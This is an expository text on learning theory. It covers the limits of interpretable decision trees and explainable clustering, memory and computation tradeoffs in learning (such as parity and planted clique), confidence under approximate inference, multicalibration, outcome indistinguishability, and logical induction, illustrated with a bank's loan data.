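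### Three possibilities for trees

Whether simple models can come close to a complex function is a mathematical question, and Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, answer it for decision trees. They fix a function to approximate and a class of simple tests that the tree may use as questions. The class must have a finite VC dimension. Exactly one of these then holds:

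- For some distribution of inputs, no finite tree gets the error below a certain level.
- Trees can get as close as anyone wants for every distribution, but no formula based on the desired error limits how deep they must be.
- A single depth is enough for every distribution and every desired error above zero.

One might have expected cases in between, where the depth grows slowly as the permitted error shrinks. There are none.

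Bressan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that outputs "yes" for points inside a ball of radius 1, which in two dimensions is a disc. If every test compares only the horizontal coordinate with a cutoff, the tree can't distinguish a point in the disc from a point outside it directly above, so it fails on some distributions. If each test can check which side of any straight line a point is on (a halfspace test), trees can approximate the disc as closely as desired. But the more tightly the points crowd around the circle, the more lines the tree needs to follow the curve.

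Suppose no points fall between radius 1 and radius 1.1. A regular octagon drawn around the disc fits inside that gap, so a tree can check its eight sides in turn and classify every point correctly, wherever the remaining points are. With a gap of 0.01, the polygon needs 23 sides.

The proof uses boosting, which combines weak models into a strong one. Suppose that, for some fixed depth d, every distribution has a tree of depth d that beats guessing by a fixed margin. For any finite set of inputs, a theorem from game theory then gives a mixture of such trees in which a clear majority is right on every input. Sampling r trees from the mixture is enough to preserve the majority, and r doesn't depend on the desired error. Attaching each tree to the leaves of the one before gives a single tree of depth r × d that computes the majority vote, and a sampling argument extends the result from finite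 sets to whole distributions. If no such d exists, each depth has a distribution on which its trees don't beat guessing by a fixed margin, and mixing those distributions produces one for which no limit on depth holds.

A tree of constant depth can still be far too deep to read. If d is 5 and r is 100, reaching a prediction for one applicant may take 500 questions. The theorem also doesn't provide a method for finding the tree or an estimate of how much data that would take.

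### Ten bits that need 1,024 leaves

With ten yes-or-no columns, every function belongs to the constant-depth case, because a tree can identify the whole row by asking ten questions. But a tree with ten levels can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves, and computing parity (whether the number of yeses is odd or even) requires all of them.

A tree that correctly outputs whether an odd number of the ten bits are 1 must check all ten bits before reaching any leaf. If it skipped a bit, changing that bit would change the right answer but lead to the same leaf, so the leaf would be wrong for one of the two rows. Each leaf therefore covers only one of the 1,024 possible rows.

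Accepting some errors barely helps. If all rows are equally common, a leaf reached after checking fewer than ten bits is right exactly half the time. A tree that checks at most nine bits on any path is therefore no more accurate than random guessing, and 90% accuracy requires at least 820 leaves that are each reached after checking all ten bits.

Noise doesn't help the small trees here. If chance flips 20% of the outcomes, the full tree has an error of 20% and the shallower ones have 50%. Any tree within one percentage point of the best needs at least 990 leaves. None of the models in the Rashomon set is simple, because parity violates the assumption that a simple model is always nearby.

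Parity is easy to describe, though, as whether the number of ones is odd. If the table had a column with that number, a tree with 11 leaves would be enough, one for each count from 0 to 10. So a function may look complex only because the table lacks the right column, and an expert who adds it can improve readability more than a better search algorithm would.

### The price of a readable clustering

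Mathematicians have worked out how much worse a clustering can get when it has to be simple. A clustering sorts rows into groups without any outcomes to predict. The *k-medians* method picks k centres and assigns each row to the nearest one. The distance between two rows is the sum of their differences in each column, and a clustering is better when the total distance from rows to their centres is smaller. The groups can be hard to describe, since the borders between them may depend on many columns at once.

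A threshold tree is easier to follow. It asks questions such as "Is income below $40,000?", and each of its k leaves is one group. In 2020, Dasgupta, Frost, Moshkovitz and Rashtchian asked how much this can raise the cost in the worst case. *Nearly-Tight and Oblivious Algorithms for Explainable Clustering* (2021) conjectured a formula for a simple random method, and *The Price of Explainability for Clustering* (2023) proved it. The cost rises by a factor of at most

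1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(k − 1))

For three groups, the factor is 2.5, so if the best three groups have an average distance of 4 between rows and their centres, some tree with two questions has an average distance of at most 10. For ten groups, the factor is about 3.8.

The method starts from the centres of an ordinary clustering. It picks a column and a cutoff at random, keeps the cut if it separates centres that are still together, and repeats until each centre has its own leaf. To prove the bound for two centres, let D be the distance between them and a the distance from some row to its own centre. The cut sends the row to the wrong side only if it falls between the row and its centre, which happens with probability at most a/D. The row is then at most a + D from the other centre. Its expected distance is therefore at most a + (a/D) × D = 2a, which is the formula's value for k = 2.

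No better way of building the tree can avoid this growth. *Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means* (2021) notes that the 2020 work proved that the factor must rise at least in proportion to the logarithm of k. The same paper shows that the factor grows much faster for *k-means*, which adds up squared distances and so penalises a misplaced row more heavily. For k-means, it grows at least in proportion to k/log k. These are all worst cases. If a few cutoffs cleanly separate the bank's borrowers into groups, the tree groups them as well as an unrestricted method would.

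## What can be learned with limited memory or computing?

For some problems, a learner with too little memory can't find the answer even when the data are sufficient to determine it. For others, every known method that makes full use of the data would take too long to be practical. A guarantee that ignores these limits may apply to a procedure that nobody can run.

The bank's error bound from the introduction holds for whichever three-rule list the learner returns, so it avoids this problem. Many results in statistics instead give the smallest error that any procedure could achieve with a given amount of data. Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz (2023) point out in *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* that this literature almost always assumes a single agent with all the data and essentially unlimited computing power. If the bank relies on such a result but runs a faster method, the guarantee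 doesn't cover that method.

### A hidden rule over 100 columns

Parity, which small trees can't fit, also shows how much memory can matter. Suppose a table has 100 yes-or-no columns with random answers, and someone has secretly picked a set of these columns. The outcome is 1 if a row has an odd number of yeses in the secret columns, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees the rows one at a time and has to find the set. Writing down the rule takes only 100 bits, one per column.

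Each row gives an equation. For example, if a row has yeses only in columns 3, 8 and 41 and an outcome of 1, an odd number of those columns must be in the set. If another row has yeses only in columns 3 and 8 and an outcome of 0, adding the two equations cancels the shared columns, so column 41 must be in the set. Most rows are longer but work the same way. With 110 rows, there is less than a 0.1% chance that the equations leave more than one possible set. But the learner has to store about 100 equations of 101 bits each, or roughly 10,000 bits.

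A learner with little memory can test one candidate set at a time, moving to the next as soon as the candidate makes a wrong prediction. It stops after 120 correct predictions in a row, when the candidate is almost certainly right. This takes only 107 bits of memory, 100 to store the candidate and 7 to count the correct predictions. A wrong candidate lasts two rows on average, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, so the search uses about 1.3 × 10³⁰ rows on average. At a billion rows per second, that would take 40 trillion years.

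Raz (2016) proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* that any learner with fewer than n²/25 bits of memory needs a number of rows that grows exponentially with n to learn a parity, where n is the number of columns. For n = 100, the limit is 400 bits. *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces* (2017) notes that this holds even if the learner only has to learn the parity approximately. That makes sense, because a candidate that is wrong about a single column predicts no better than a coin flip.

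"Nothing in between" is true only up to constants. Raz notes that a learner can solve the equations with about n²/4 bits, or 2,500 when n = 100. After k equations, it can rearrange them so that each of the first k columns appears in exactly one equation. It then stores only the other 100 − k columns, which takes k(100 − k) bits, a number that peaks at k = 50. This method needs about 200 rows, because it discards those that don't fit the pattern. Raz's theorem doesn't cover memories between 400 and 2,500 bits. It also describes only how the number of rows grows with n, so it gives no exact figure for n = 100. Such gaps are normal, and Berg and colleagues knew of no nontrivial problem for which anyone had worked out the full trade-off between memory and samples.

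### Why a small memory fails

Raz represents a learner as a diagram with one layer for each row of data. Each point in a layer is one possible state of the learner's memory, so the diagram for a learner with 400 bits of memory has 2⁴⁰⁰ points per layer. Each new row moves the learner to a point in the next layer.

A learner that stores only equations must at some stage hold 20 independent ones on its way to the answer. To reach a particular target memory content with 20 equations, its stored equations must come to overlap with those 20 one step at a time. A new row increases the overlap only if it is a combination of the equations already stored (at most 20) and the 20 in the target. At most 2⁴⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible rows are such combinations, so the chance that a new row increases the overlap is at most 2⁻⁶⁰.

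This has to happen 20 times, and the chance of that over 2²⁰ rows (about a million) is at most (2²⁰ × 2⁻⁶⁰)²⁰ = 2⁻⁸⁰⁰. There are 2⁴⁰⁰ points in each of about 2²⁰ layers, so the chance of reaching any point with 20 equations is at most 2⁻³⁸⁰. With 10,000 bits of memory, there would be too many points for this calculation to rule anything out.

A real learner can store anything, such as counts or scrambled fragments of rows, and most of Raz's work went into handling this. He showed that any learner with a small memory can be converted into one that stores equations and behaves almost identically. Each possible memory content of the converted learner corresponds to some equations, and all the sets that satisfy them are almost equally likely to be the secret set. The conversion greatly increases the number of possible memory contents, so the argument works only if the memory is a small enough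 fraction of n².

The theorem doesn't depend on any unproved assumption, which is rare for results about what computers can't do. Raz used it to design an encryption scheme whose key is the secret set. By the formula, a million-bit key would be safe from any attacker with less than 5 gigabytes of memory, unless its owners used it an exponential number of times.

The proof assumes that the learner sees each row only once, but the bank has its old loans on disk and can read them again. Garg, Raz and Tal showed in 2019 that a learner that reads the data twice still needs either memory of order n^1.5 or a number of rows exponential in √n. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (2023) proves that the original trade-off, memory of order n² bits or exponentially many rows, holds for any fixed number of readings. Neither result covers a learner that can look up any stored row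 any number of times.

Similar limits apply to learning readable models. A small decision tree can compute a parity over a few columns, meaning whether an odd number of them equal 1. *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* cites earlier work showing that learners for some classes of decision trees need either memory that grows faster than linearly in n, the number of columns, or more rows than any polynomial in n.

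### Learning from averages

Raz was answering a question that came out of work on more ordinary statistics. Steinhardt and Duchi (2015), in *Minimax rates for memory-bounded sparse linear regression*, studied a weighted sum over d columns in which only k of the weights are not zero. They proved that a learner with B bits of memory needs at least on the order of

kd / (Bε)

rows to estimate the weights with error ε. When the columns are uncorrelated and equally variable, their own algorithm comes close, with about kd/(Bε²) rows. In the slides for a talk on this work, *Minimax Rates for Memory-Constrained Sparse Linear Regression* (2015), they put the number of rows without a memory limit at about (k/ε) log d, where ε is now a limit on the squared error.

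Suppose that ten of a million genetic markers affect a disease, and that ε = 0.1. Ignoring constants, the formula gives about 1,400 rows without a memory limit and at least 100,000 with 1,000 bits of memory. Recording which ten markers matter takes only 200 bits, but the learner needs more memory to keep track of the other candidates until it can rule them out.

This trade-off is mild, because halving the memory only doubles the lower bound on rows. In a 2015 version of their paper on memory and communication, Steinhardt and colleagues asked whether any problem becomes infeasible when memory is limited to roughly the size of one example. They proposed parity, and originally conjectured that with n columns a learner needs either n²/4 bits or 2^(n/4) rows. Raz proved the conjecture apart from its constants, which he showed were too large. With 100 columns, a learner can wait for rows whose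 last 25 answers are all "no", which turn up about once in 34 million rows, and then essentially solve a 75-column problem with about 1,400 bits.

Their paper also connects memory to the *statistical query* model, in which a learner never sees individual rows. The learner chooses a function that gives each row a value between −1 and 1, and receives the function's average over the whole population, with an error of at most a tolerance τ (tau). The bank might ask what share of applicants both pay late and default, and get an answer accurate to within one percentage point. Many common learners can work this way, including a greedy tree learner, which needs only the share of defaulters on each side of a possible split.

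Steinhardt and colleagues proved that if a class is learnable from a reasonable number of such averages, it is also learnable with little memory. Each answer a learner gets determines its next question, and storing every answer would take too much memory. But the learner only has to remember answers that eliminate at least half of the remaining candidates, since it can treat every other answer as the expected one. With the bank's 16 million three-rule lists, at most 23 such answers can occur before only one list is left. The proof shows that such a learner exists, but working out which answer to expect could take an impractical amount of computing.

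For sparse regression, this approach needs memory that grows with k instead of d, ignoring logarithmic factors. But the number of rows its guarantee requires grows with k⁸, which is a factor of 100 million for the ten markers.

Parity is nearly impossible to learn from averages. Even a nearly right candidate set of columns predicts no better than a coin flip, so the averages can't be used to tell whether a guess is close. A 1994 bound implies that, for 100 columns, even 5 billion queries with a tolerance of about one in ten billion are not enough.

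The same difficulty arises when the rows are split among people who can send only short messages about them. Suppose each person has 25 rows of the 100-column table and may send 25 bits. If rows and bits per person stay at a quarter of the number of columns, the number of people needed to find the set grows exponentially with the number of columns. Without a limit on messages, four people would have a decent chance of finding it. If each person had 100 rows, one bit each would be enough for a group whose size is proportional to the number of columns, because each person could often find the set alone and report whether one particular column is in it.

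### Regression and optimisation

Parity is an artificial rule, so researchers looked for similar limits in methods that people use every day. For ordinary linear regression with d columns, Sharan, Sidford and Valiant (2019) proved in *Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Linear Regression with Small Error* that a learner with at most d²/4 bits of memory needs on the order of d × log log(1/ε) rows to reach a very small error ε. With somewhat more than d² bits, d rows are enough. The double logarithm grows so slowly that it is below 4 even for ε = 10⁻¹⁶, so the theorem shows that a learner with little memory needs more rows, but not that it needs many more. Dagan and colleagues (2019) found in *Space lower bounds for linear prediction* that regression and finding an approximate linear separator both require memory of at least order d² in one natural streaming setting.

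Fitting a weighted sum with d weights usually means finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped (*convex*) function of those weights. In each query, the algorithm picks a point and receives the function's height and slope there. Gradient descent moves downhill and stores little more than its current position, which takes about d numbers. Cutting-plane methods use each slope to rule out part of the space, and they need about d² numbers to describe what is left.

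Gradient descent needs about 1/α² queries to get within α (alpha) of the lowest value, while cutting-plane methods need about d × ln(1/α). For d = 10,000 and α = 10⁻⁶, that is about a trillion queries for gradient descent and 140,000 for cutting-plane methods. Most people still use gradient descent, partly because the total computing time of cutting-plane methods grows with d³.

Whether some method could combine the small memory of one with the few queries of the other was a published open problem from 2019. In July 2026, Menart, Nikolov and Shamir (2026) gave the strongest general answer so far in *Stronger Memory-Query Tradeoffs for Convex Optimization*. Ignoring logarithms, they proved that any algorithm with m bits of memory needs at least

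d² / √m

queries in the worst case, once α is small enough compared with 1/d. With memory of about d bits and d = 10,000, that comes to a million queries, compared with about 10,000 for an algorithm with enough memory. Their worst-case function contains a barrier built from a large random table. An algorithm that can't memorise the table has to keep spending queries to find directions that avoid the barrier.

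For deterministic algorithms, which make no random choices, a small cut in memory can sharply increase the number of queries needed. With memory of order d² × log(1/α), a known method needs about d queries. If memory falls below d² by only a logarithmic factor, every deterministic algorithm needs at least about d^(4/3). For d = 10,000, this is an increase from 10,000 queries to about 215,000, again ignoring logarithms. Earlier results had shown such a large increase only for much bigger cuts in memory.

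Yu and Blanchard (2026) proved a much steeper trade-off in *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems*, dated 24 November 2026. Here the algorithm looks for a hidden region that contains a ball of radius ε. After each wrong guess, it receives a flat boundary with the whole region on one side. With d^(1+δ) × log(1/ε) bits of memory, for any δ between 0 and 1, it needs at least about

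(d × ln(1/ε))^(d^((1−δ)/8))

queries, ignoring logarithmic factors in the outer exponent. When δ is below 1, the number of queries therefore grows exponentially in a power of d. A family of known algorithms has the same form of trade-off but with d^(1−δ) in the exponent, so the true cost lies somewhere between the two.

This result applies only when ε is at most e⁻ᵈ. For d = 100, that is about 10⁻⁴⁴, far finer than the roughly 16 digits that computers normally keep. The result also doesn't carry over to minimising a function, which can be easier than finding a hidden region. When ε is above 1/√d, gradient descent needs as few queries as any method, so extra memory doesn't help.

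Limiting both a learner's memory and how often it updates can hurt it far more than limiting either one. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* for a learner that repeatedly chooses among K options and sees how well each choice turns out. A website testing 10,000 advertisements could do nearly as well as possible with a tiny memory if it updated after every visitor, or with a handful of updates if it had plenty of memory. With only W bits of memory, it needs on the order of K/W updates to do that well, or about 100 updates if it has 100 bits.

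These limits don't matter for a bank with 100 columns, which can easily store 100² numbers. For a network the size of TabPFN-3, with 53 million parameters, storing d² numbers would take about 11 petabytes. The theorems don't directly cover such a network, because training it minimises a function that isn't convex, but the memory requirement helps explain why people train networks with variants of gradient descent.

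### Enough data but no fast method

Computing time can be a tighter limit than memory. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of columns that varies most from row to row. Sparse principal component analysis uses only k of the d columns, which makes the sum easier to read. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 genes rise and fall together. An exhaustive search considers the 100 genes jointly, so it needs only about k × ln d rows, or roughly 900, but it has to try about 10²⁴² sets of genes.

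A fast method can check the genes one at a time. The shared pattern is spread over 100 genes, so it changes each gene's variance by only about 1%. Detecting a change that small takes on the order of 100² = 10,000 rows, ignoring constants and assuming a shared pattern of fixed strength. In general, known fast methods all need about k² rows to find a pattern spread over k genes, even though a much smaller table contains enough information to find it.

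Berthet and Rigollet found strong evidence in 2013 that faster methods can't exist, though nobody has proved it. They showed that a fast method close to the limit of exhaustive search would also solve the *planted clique* problem. In this problem, coin flips decide which pairs among a million people are friends. Someone then secretly picks a group and makes all its members friends with one another, and the task is to find that group. Chance alone produces groups of mutual friends only up to a size of about 40, so an exhaustive search could find a planted group somewhat larger than that. Known fast methods need a group of about √1,000,000 = 1,000. The planted clique conjecture is that no fast method can find groups much smaller than this.

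The conjecture is still unproved. A proof would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly. GeekRadar's *AI agents are tackling P versus NP* (2026) described that question as open on 29 November 2026. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October does not settle the conjecture. That hypothesis concerned whether 3-SAT takes exponential time, and simple methods already solve planted clique much faster than that, though still too slowly to be practical.

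Still, the refutation is a reason not to treat such conjectures as facts. AI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about the limits of approximation. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) recounts how three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own as rumours of the AI proof spread. Neither the refutation nor the proof is much evidence about planted clique, which concerns typical random inputs rather than worst-case ones.

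The statistical query model provides some independent support. In 2013, Feldman, Grigorescu and colleagues proved that learners limited to averages can't efficiently find planted groups much smaller than √n in a closely related version of the problem. But the same kind of evidence would suggest that parity is hard to learn, and it can be learned easily by solving equations. A similar shortcut for planted clique would be surprising, but the proof doesn't rule one out.

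In *Lower bounds on the performance of polynomial-time algorithms for sparse linear regression*, Zhang, Wainwright and Jordan (2014) proved a gap between fast and optimal algorithms, using a standard worst-case assumption closely related to P ≠ NP rather than the assumed hardness of planted clique. The gap applies to the hardest tables. *Sparse Linear Regression is Easy on Random Supports* (2025) finds that the problem becomes easy when the columns that matter are chosen at random.

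Demanding reliability can also narrow the gap between fast methods and the best possible ones. In *Does Robustness Imply Tractability?*, Steinhardt let an adversary choose all the friendships among people outside the planted group. The adversary can then create convincing decoys, so even unlimited computing can't recover a group much smaller than √n. Fast methods may therefore lose little when the guarantee has to withstand an adversary, though this doesn't prove that a fast method reaches √n.

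### Small memories, small models

Low memory use doesn't make a learner understandable. A learner with 107 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁷ possible memory contents, and its rule for moving between them can be arbitrarily complex. Gradient descent needs little memory beyond the model itself, but the model may have millions of weights. Conversely, equation solving needs far more memory than testing candidates one at a time, but a student can follow every step.

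Finding a short model can also take much more memory than writing it down, as the hidden parity shows. So if the bank fails to find a good readable model, it can't conclude that none exists unless it ran an exact search, such as GOSDT's, to the end.

Some tasks also can't be learned accurately with a very short model, however much computing the learner has. In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) studied the task of learning to recognise members of a group from n examples, each with d measurements. The evidence is spread thinly over all the measurements. For moderate n, an accurate model must retain on the order of d/n bits of information about its training examples, beyond information about the group itself. With 10,000 measurements, this is roughly 10,000 bits when n is 1 and 100 bits when n is 100, ignoring constants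 and logarithms.

The bank's choice of a three-rule list contains at most 24 bits of information, because there are only 16 million lists. Such a list would fail at this task even if the bank could search all of them instantly. Predicting defaults on the bank's loans is probably easier, since a single column such as late payments is already a good predictor. But the result may help explain why short models do poorly on rare kinds of cases, which have only a few examples in the table.

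## Can an algorithm allow for reasoning it had no time to finish?

Limits on computing also matter after training, because a program that uses a model may have to answer before it has considered every possibility. Its confidence should then fall to allow for what it skipped. Simple methods for making this adjustment have worked well in experiments. Other methods guarantee that a model's predictions will pass every check of a stated, limited kind. These methods reduce accuracy only slightly but can need a lot of data. The most ambitious theory covers uncertainty about mathematics itself, but its algorithm is far too slow to run.

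### A confident answer from an unfinished search

Suppose the bank scans paper application forms, and a program has to read a code of four handwritten characters. Each character can be any of 32 symbols, so there are 32⁴, or about a million, possible readings. The model gives every reading a score, and the probability of a reading is its score divided by the sum of all the scores.

A computer can add up a million scores, but a whole line of handwriting has far too many possible readings to score them all. Programs therefore use *approximate inference*, which often means examining only the most promising candidates. Suppose the program examines 1,000 readings of the code. The best one scores 99, and the other 999 score 1 in total. If the program divides by the total for these 1,000, it reports 99% confidence. But if the million or so readings it skipped average just 0.0001 each, they add about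 105 to the total, and the correct probability is 99/205, or 48%.

A rough estimate of the missing total is enough to fix most of this:

| Estimated total for the skipped readings | Reported confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (ignore them) | 99% |
| 50 | 66% |
| 105 (correct) | 48% |
| 200 | 33% |

Such an estimate can take little computation. If a coarse model scores each character separately and multiplies the four scores, the total over all million readings is the product of four sums, which takes only 128 scores to compute.

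### Reified context models

*Beam search*, a common search method, works from left to right. With a width of 10, it keeps the ten best beginnings of a word, extends each by every possible next letter, and again keeps the ten best, treating everything it drops as impossible.

The reified context models of Steinhardt and Liang keep ten patterns instead. After three letters, one pattern might be "car", another "any letter, then ar", and another "any two letters, then r". The program also keeps a catch-all pattern that leaves every letter open, so each possible word fits at least one pattern. At each step, it extends the patterns with every possible next letter and keeps the ten most probable. Each pattern it drops merges into the most specific remaining pattern that covers it. The amount of context the program keeps is therefore a variable in the model, with more detail for likely words and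 less for unlikely ones.

With so few patterns, the program can compute exact probabilities for this simplified model. These probabilities can still be wrong for the task if the patterns are badly chosen, so the method gives a better estimate of confidence but doesn't guarantee that the estimate is correct. Beam search is the special case where every pattern specifies all its letters and the catch-all has a weight of zero. Steinhardt and Liang suggest improving existing beam-search programs by learning that weight from data.

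They tested the method on handwritten words, with each letter shrunk to 8 by 4 pixels. They sorted the words by the program's confidence and measured how many it could read before its accuracy fell below 99%.

| Method | Accuracy on all words | Share of words read at 99% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search, width 10 | 87.1% | 16% |
| Reified contexts, 10 patterns | 88.5% | 82% |
| Beam search, width 200 (nearly exact) | – | 86% |

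Beam search and reified contexts had nearly the same overall accuracy, but very different confidence estimates. If the bank had 10,000 words to read and wanted 99% accuracy on those it left to the computer, people would read 8,400 words with beam search and 1,800 with reified contexts. The test set had only about 690 words, so the 16% that beam search could read at that accuracy is about 110 words with one error, and one more error could have changed that share a lot. But over a wide range of confidence, beam search's more confident answers were no more likely to be right, and one or two words wouldn't change that.

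The catch-all also helps in training. In a speech task, the learner had transcripts but not the alignment between sounds and letters. Ordinary beam search found a valid alignment for only 2 of the 746 training examples and learned nothing. The method using reified contexts did learn from the same data, and it did better than a method that used a simpler model to fix the alignments in advance.

Language models mostly avoid this problem. They compute a probability for every possible next word, so the probabilities of all complete texts add up to 1 without any search. But when the text has to meet a condition, such as fitting the format of a form, the total probability of the texts that meet it is unknown. Suppose a model starts half its texts with A and half with B, and only 1% of the continuations after A meet the condition, while all those after B do. About 1% of acceptable texts should then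 start with A, but a program that just blocks forbidden words as they come up will still start half its texts with A.

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models* (2025) presents a practical remedy. Checking every word in the vocabulary at each step is slow, so the program draws a word, checks only that one, and draws again if it fails. This gives exactly the same distribution over the next word as checking them all. It is often orders of magnitude faster, and takes more time only where acceptable words are rare. The program also makes an unbiased estimate of the total probability of the acceptable words at each step, and can use these estimates to correct the share of texts that start with A. Of the inference methods here, this is the most clearly useful today.

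### Learning from results alone

A learner can also run out of time for inference during training. *Learning with Relaxed Supervision* (Steinhardt and Liang, 2015) gives the example of a learner that sees the question "Which president is from Arkansas?" and the answer, Bill Clinton, but not the database query that connects them. The learner has to guess queries that return the right answer, and at first nearly all its guesses fail.

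Their method splits the condition "returns the right answer" into parts. A guess can violate some parts, but each violation multiplies its weight by e^(−β), where a larger β (beta) makes the learner stricter. The learner draws guesses from its current model and keeps each one with probability equal to its weight. It keeps a guess with three violations 5% of the time if β = 1, but only about three times in ten million if β = 5.

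Small values of β make training fast but less faithful to the real task. If L is the lowest loss possible under the exact condition, then a learner with a fixed β, unlimited data and perfect optimisation puts an average probability of at most

L / (1 − e^(−β))

on wrong answers. For L = 0.02, that is 21% when β = 0.1 and 2% when β = 5. In at least one setting, the amount of data needed also grows in proportion to 1/β.

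The learner adjusts β together with the model instead of fixing it in advance, keeping the average number of draws per example within a limit, such as 50. As the model improves, its guesses violate fewer parts, so β can rise without exceeding the limit. If the model can represent the truth, the best combination of model and β recovers it given unlimited data, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that the algorithm will find that combination.

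In tests on two artificial language tasks, the adaptive method needed about a tenth as many draws as a fixed β for comparable accuracy, and it ended close to the exact condition. In a review published with the paper, a NeurIPS reviewer noted that the evaluation essentially compared the method only with its own variants. Setting an explicit budget for inference is sensible, but these tests don't show that the method works on real questions.

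### Calibration for every group that a simple test can find

The bank can also ask for predictions that pass every check in a limited class, however the learner produced them. The most familiar check is *calibration*. A predictor is calibrated if about 20% of the applicants it gives a 20% risk of default do default, and the same holds for every other risk it predicts.

This is a weak requirement. In the earlier table of twelve loans, borrowers defaulted when their repayment schedule didn't match the timing of their income. Half of the twelve borrowers defaulted, so predicting 50% for everyone is calibrated. It is also calibrated among the six borrowers with seasonal incomes, because three of them defaulted. But all three borrowers with seasonal incomes and monthly repayments defaulted, so 50% is far too low for them.

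*Multicalibration* requires calibration within many groups at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, start from a collection of groups that may overlap, such as all those defined by up to four columns. For every group S in the collection and every predicted value v, they require

| average true risk of the members of S who get prediction v − v | ≤ α

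where α is the permitted error. The condition may fail for a share of at most α of each group.

Their learner reaches this by repeated correction:

1. Start by predicting 50% for everyone.
2. Look for a large enough set of people who are in the same group and get about the same prediction, but whose outcomes differ from it by more than α on average.
3. Shift all the predictions in that set by the average difference, without going below 0% or above 100%.
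4. Repeat until no such set is left.

On the twelve loans, with groups defined by two columns, four corrections are enough to get every prediction right. But the strength of the guarantee depends on which groups are checked. If default were determined by the parity of ten random columns, predicting a 50% chance of default for everyone would pass every check that uses only four of them.

Each correction also makes the predictions more accurate. Suppose 1,000 applicants in one group have a predicted risk of 20%, but 30% of them default. Raising their predictions by 10 points lowers the average squared distance from their true risks by 0.1², or 0.01. The squared distance can't fall below zero, so the loop must stop.

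The bank can therefore start from its most accurate black box instead of 50%, and a correction that changes the predictions a lot also improves them a lot. The only losses come from rounding predictions and estimating risks on a limited sample. The formal guarantee is much looser, since it lets the average squared error rise by up to 6α. For α = 0.05 that is a rise of 0.3, which is too loose to be useful because predicting 50% for everyone never gives a squared error above 0.25.

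Multicalibration's larger drawback is how much data it needs. With 100 yes-or-no columns, there are about 63 million groups defined by exactly four of them. If α is 0.1 and each group contains at least a tenth of the population, the theorem requires about 180 million loans, ignoring constants. A weaker property, *multi-accuracy*, requires only that the average prediction in each group be about right, and needs about 18,000 loans. Multicalibration needs so much more because each correction changes which sets the learner checks next, so the learner can end up fitting patterns that appear in the sample only by chance.

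The bank needs far less data to check a finished predictor on loans it held back. If it picks 500 sets in advance and each contains at least 1,000 of those loans, then by Hoeffding's inequality, all 500 observed default rates will be within about 7 percentage points of the true ones, with 95% probability. So the bank can use the correction loop today for a modest number of large groups, as long as it relies on this check rather than on the theorem. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues report no experiments, so their work doesn't show how much a typical model gains.

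The algorithm searches through every group, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. A much faster general method would solve the notoriously hard learning problem of finding a rule slightly better than chance when no rule fits the data well. The resulting predictor is also not readable, since it may contain many thousands of corrections.

### Telling real outcomes from simulated ones

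What does it mean to say that one applicant has a 20% risk, when that applicant will either default or not? Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, answer this by treating the predictor as a simulator. For each applicant, it tosses a coin weighted by the predicted risk and records a made-up outcome. The predictor passes if no test in a stated class can tell the made-up outcomes from the real ones:

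| P(test outputs 1 on real outcomes) − P(test outputs 1 on simulated outcomes) | ≤ ε

Suppose half the applicants are certain to default and the other half are certain to repay, but no fast computation can tell which are which. Predicting a 50% chance of default for everyone then passes every fast test, so an observer with limited computing power can't distinguish this prediction from the true probabilities.

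Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board that audits predictions of five-year survival. The guarantee gets harder to meet as the board gets more access:

| What the board can use | What the predictor needs |
| --- | --- |
| Patients and outcomes | Roughly multi-accuracy |
| The predictions for those patients as well | Roughly multicalibration |
| Predictions for any patient it makes up | A predictor that may have to be enormous |
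| The predictor's code | A predictor that may have to be enormous |

If the board's tests have size s, a predictor of size proportional to s/ε² is enough for the first two levels. For the third, the known construction has size s × q^O(1/ε²), where q is the number of made-up patients the board may ask about. With ε = 0.1, the exponent is on the order of 100. Under plausible assumptions about hard problems, no construction can avoid a similar increase in size at the top two levels.

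Dwork and colleagues use this to argue that auditors of risk scores in court should be able to query the algorithm, not just see its past predictions. The argument is reasonable because a predictor can pass every test on past cases and still fail one that uses queries. But the proof relies on specially constructed cases, so it doesn't show how often queries would expose faults in the scores courts actually use.

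### Betting on mathematics

Some questions have a definite answer that nobody has had time to compute, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Ordinary probability theory handles these badly because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner must be certain of it without computing anything.

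*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this with a condition that limited reasoners can meet. It treats probabilities as market prices. A share in a mathematical statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. The prices meet the *logical induction criterion* if no polynomial-time trading strategy can earn unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss.

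For example, suppose the market keeps pricing statements like "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents. A trader can sell a share in each one and pay out $1 on about one in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents per share. The trader's total profit grows without limit, so the prices violate the criterion. To satisfy it, the prices must approach 10 cents, unless some fast method predicts the digits better. Multicalibration similarly requires that the errors contain no pattern that a simple enough test can find.

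Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet the criterion. It combines a growing list of traders into one, and each day it searches for prices at which the combined trader can make almost no profit. Its probabilities become consistent in the limit, and they often reflect patterns in mathematics long before a proof is available.

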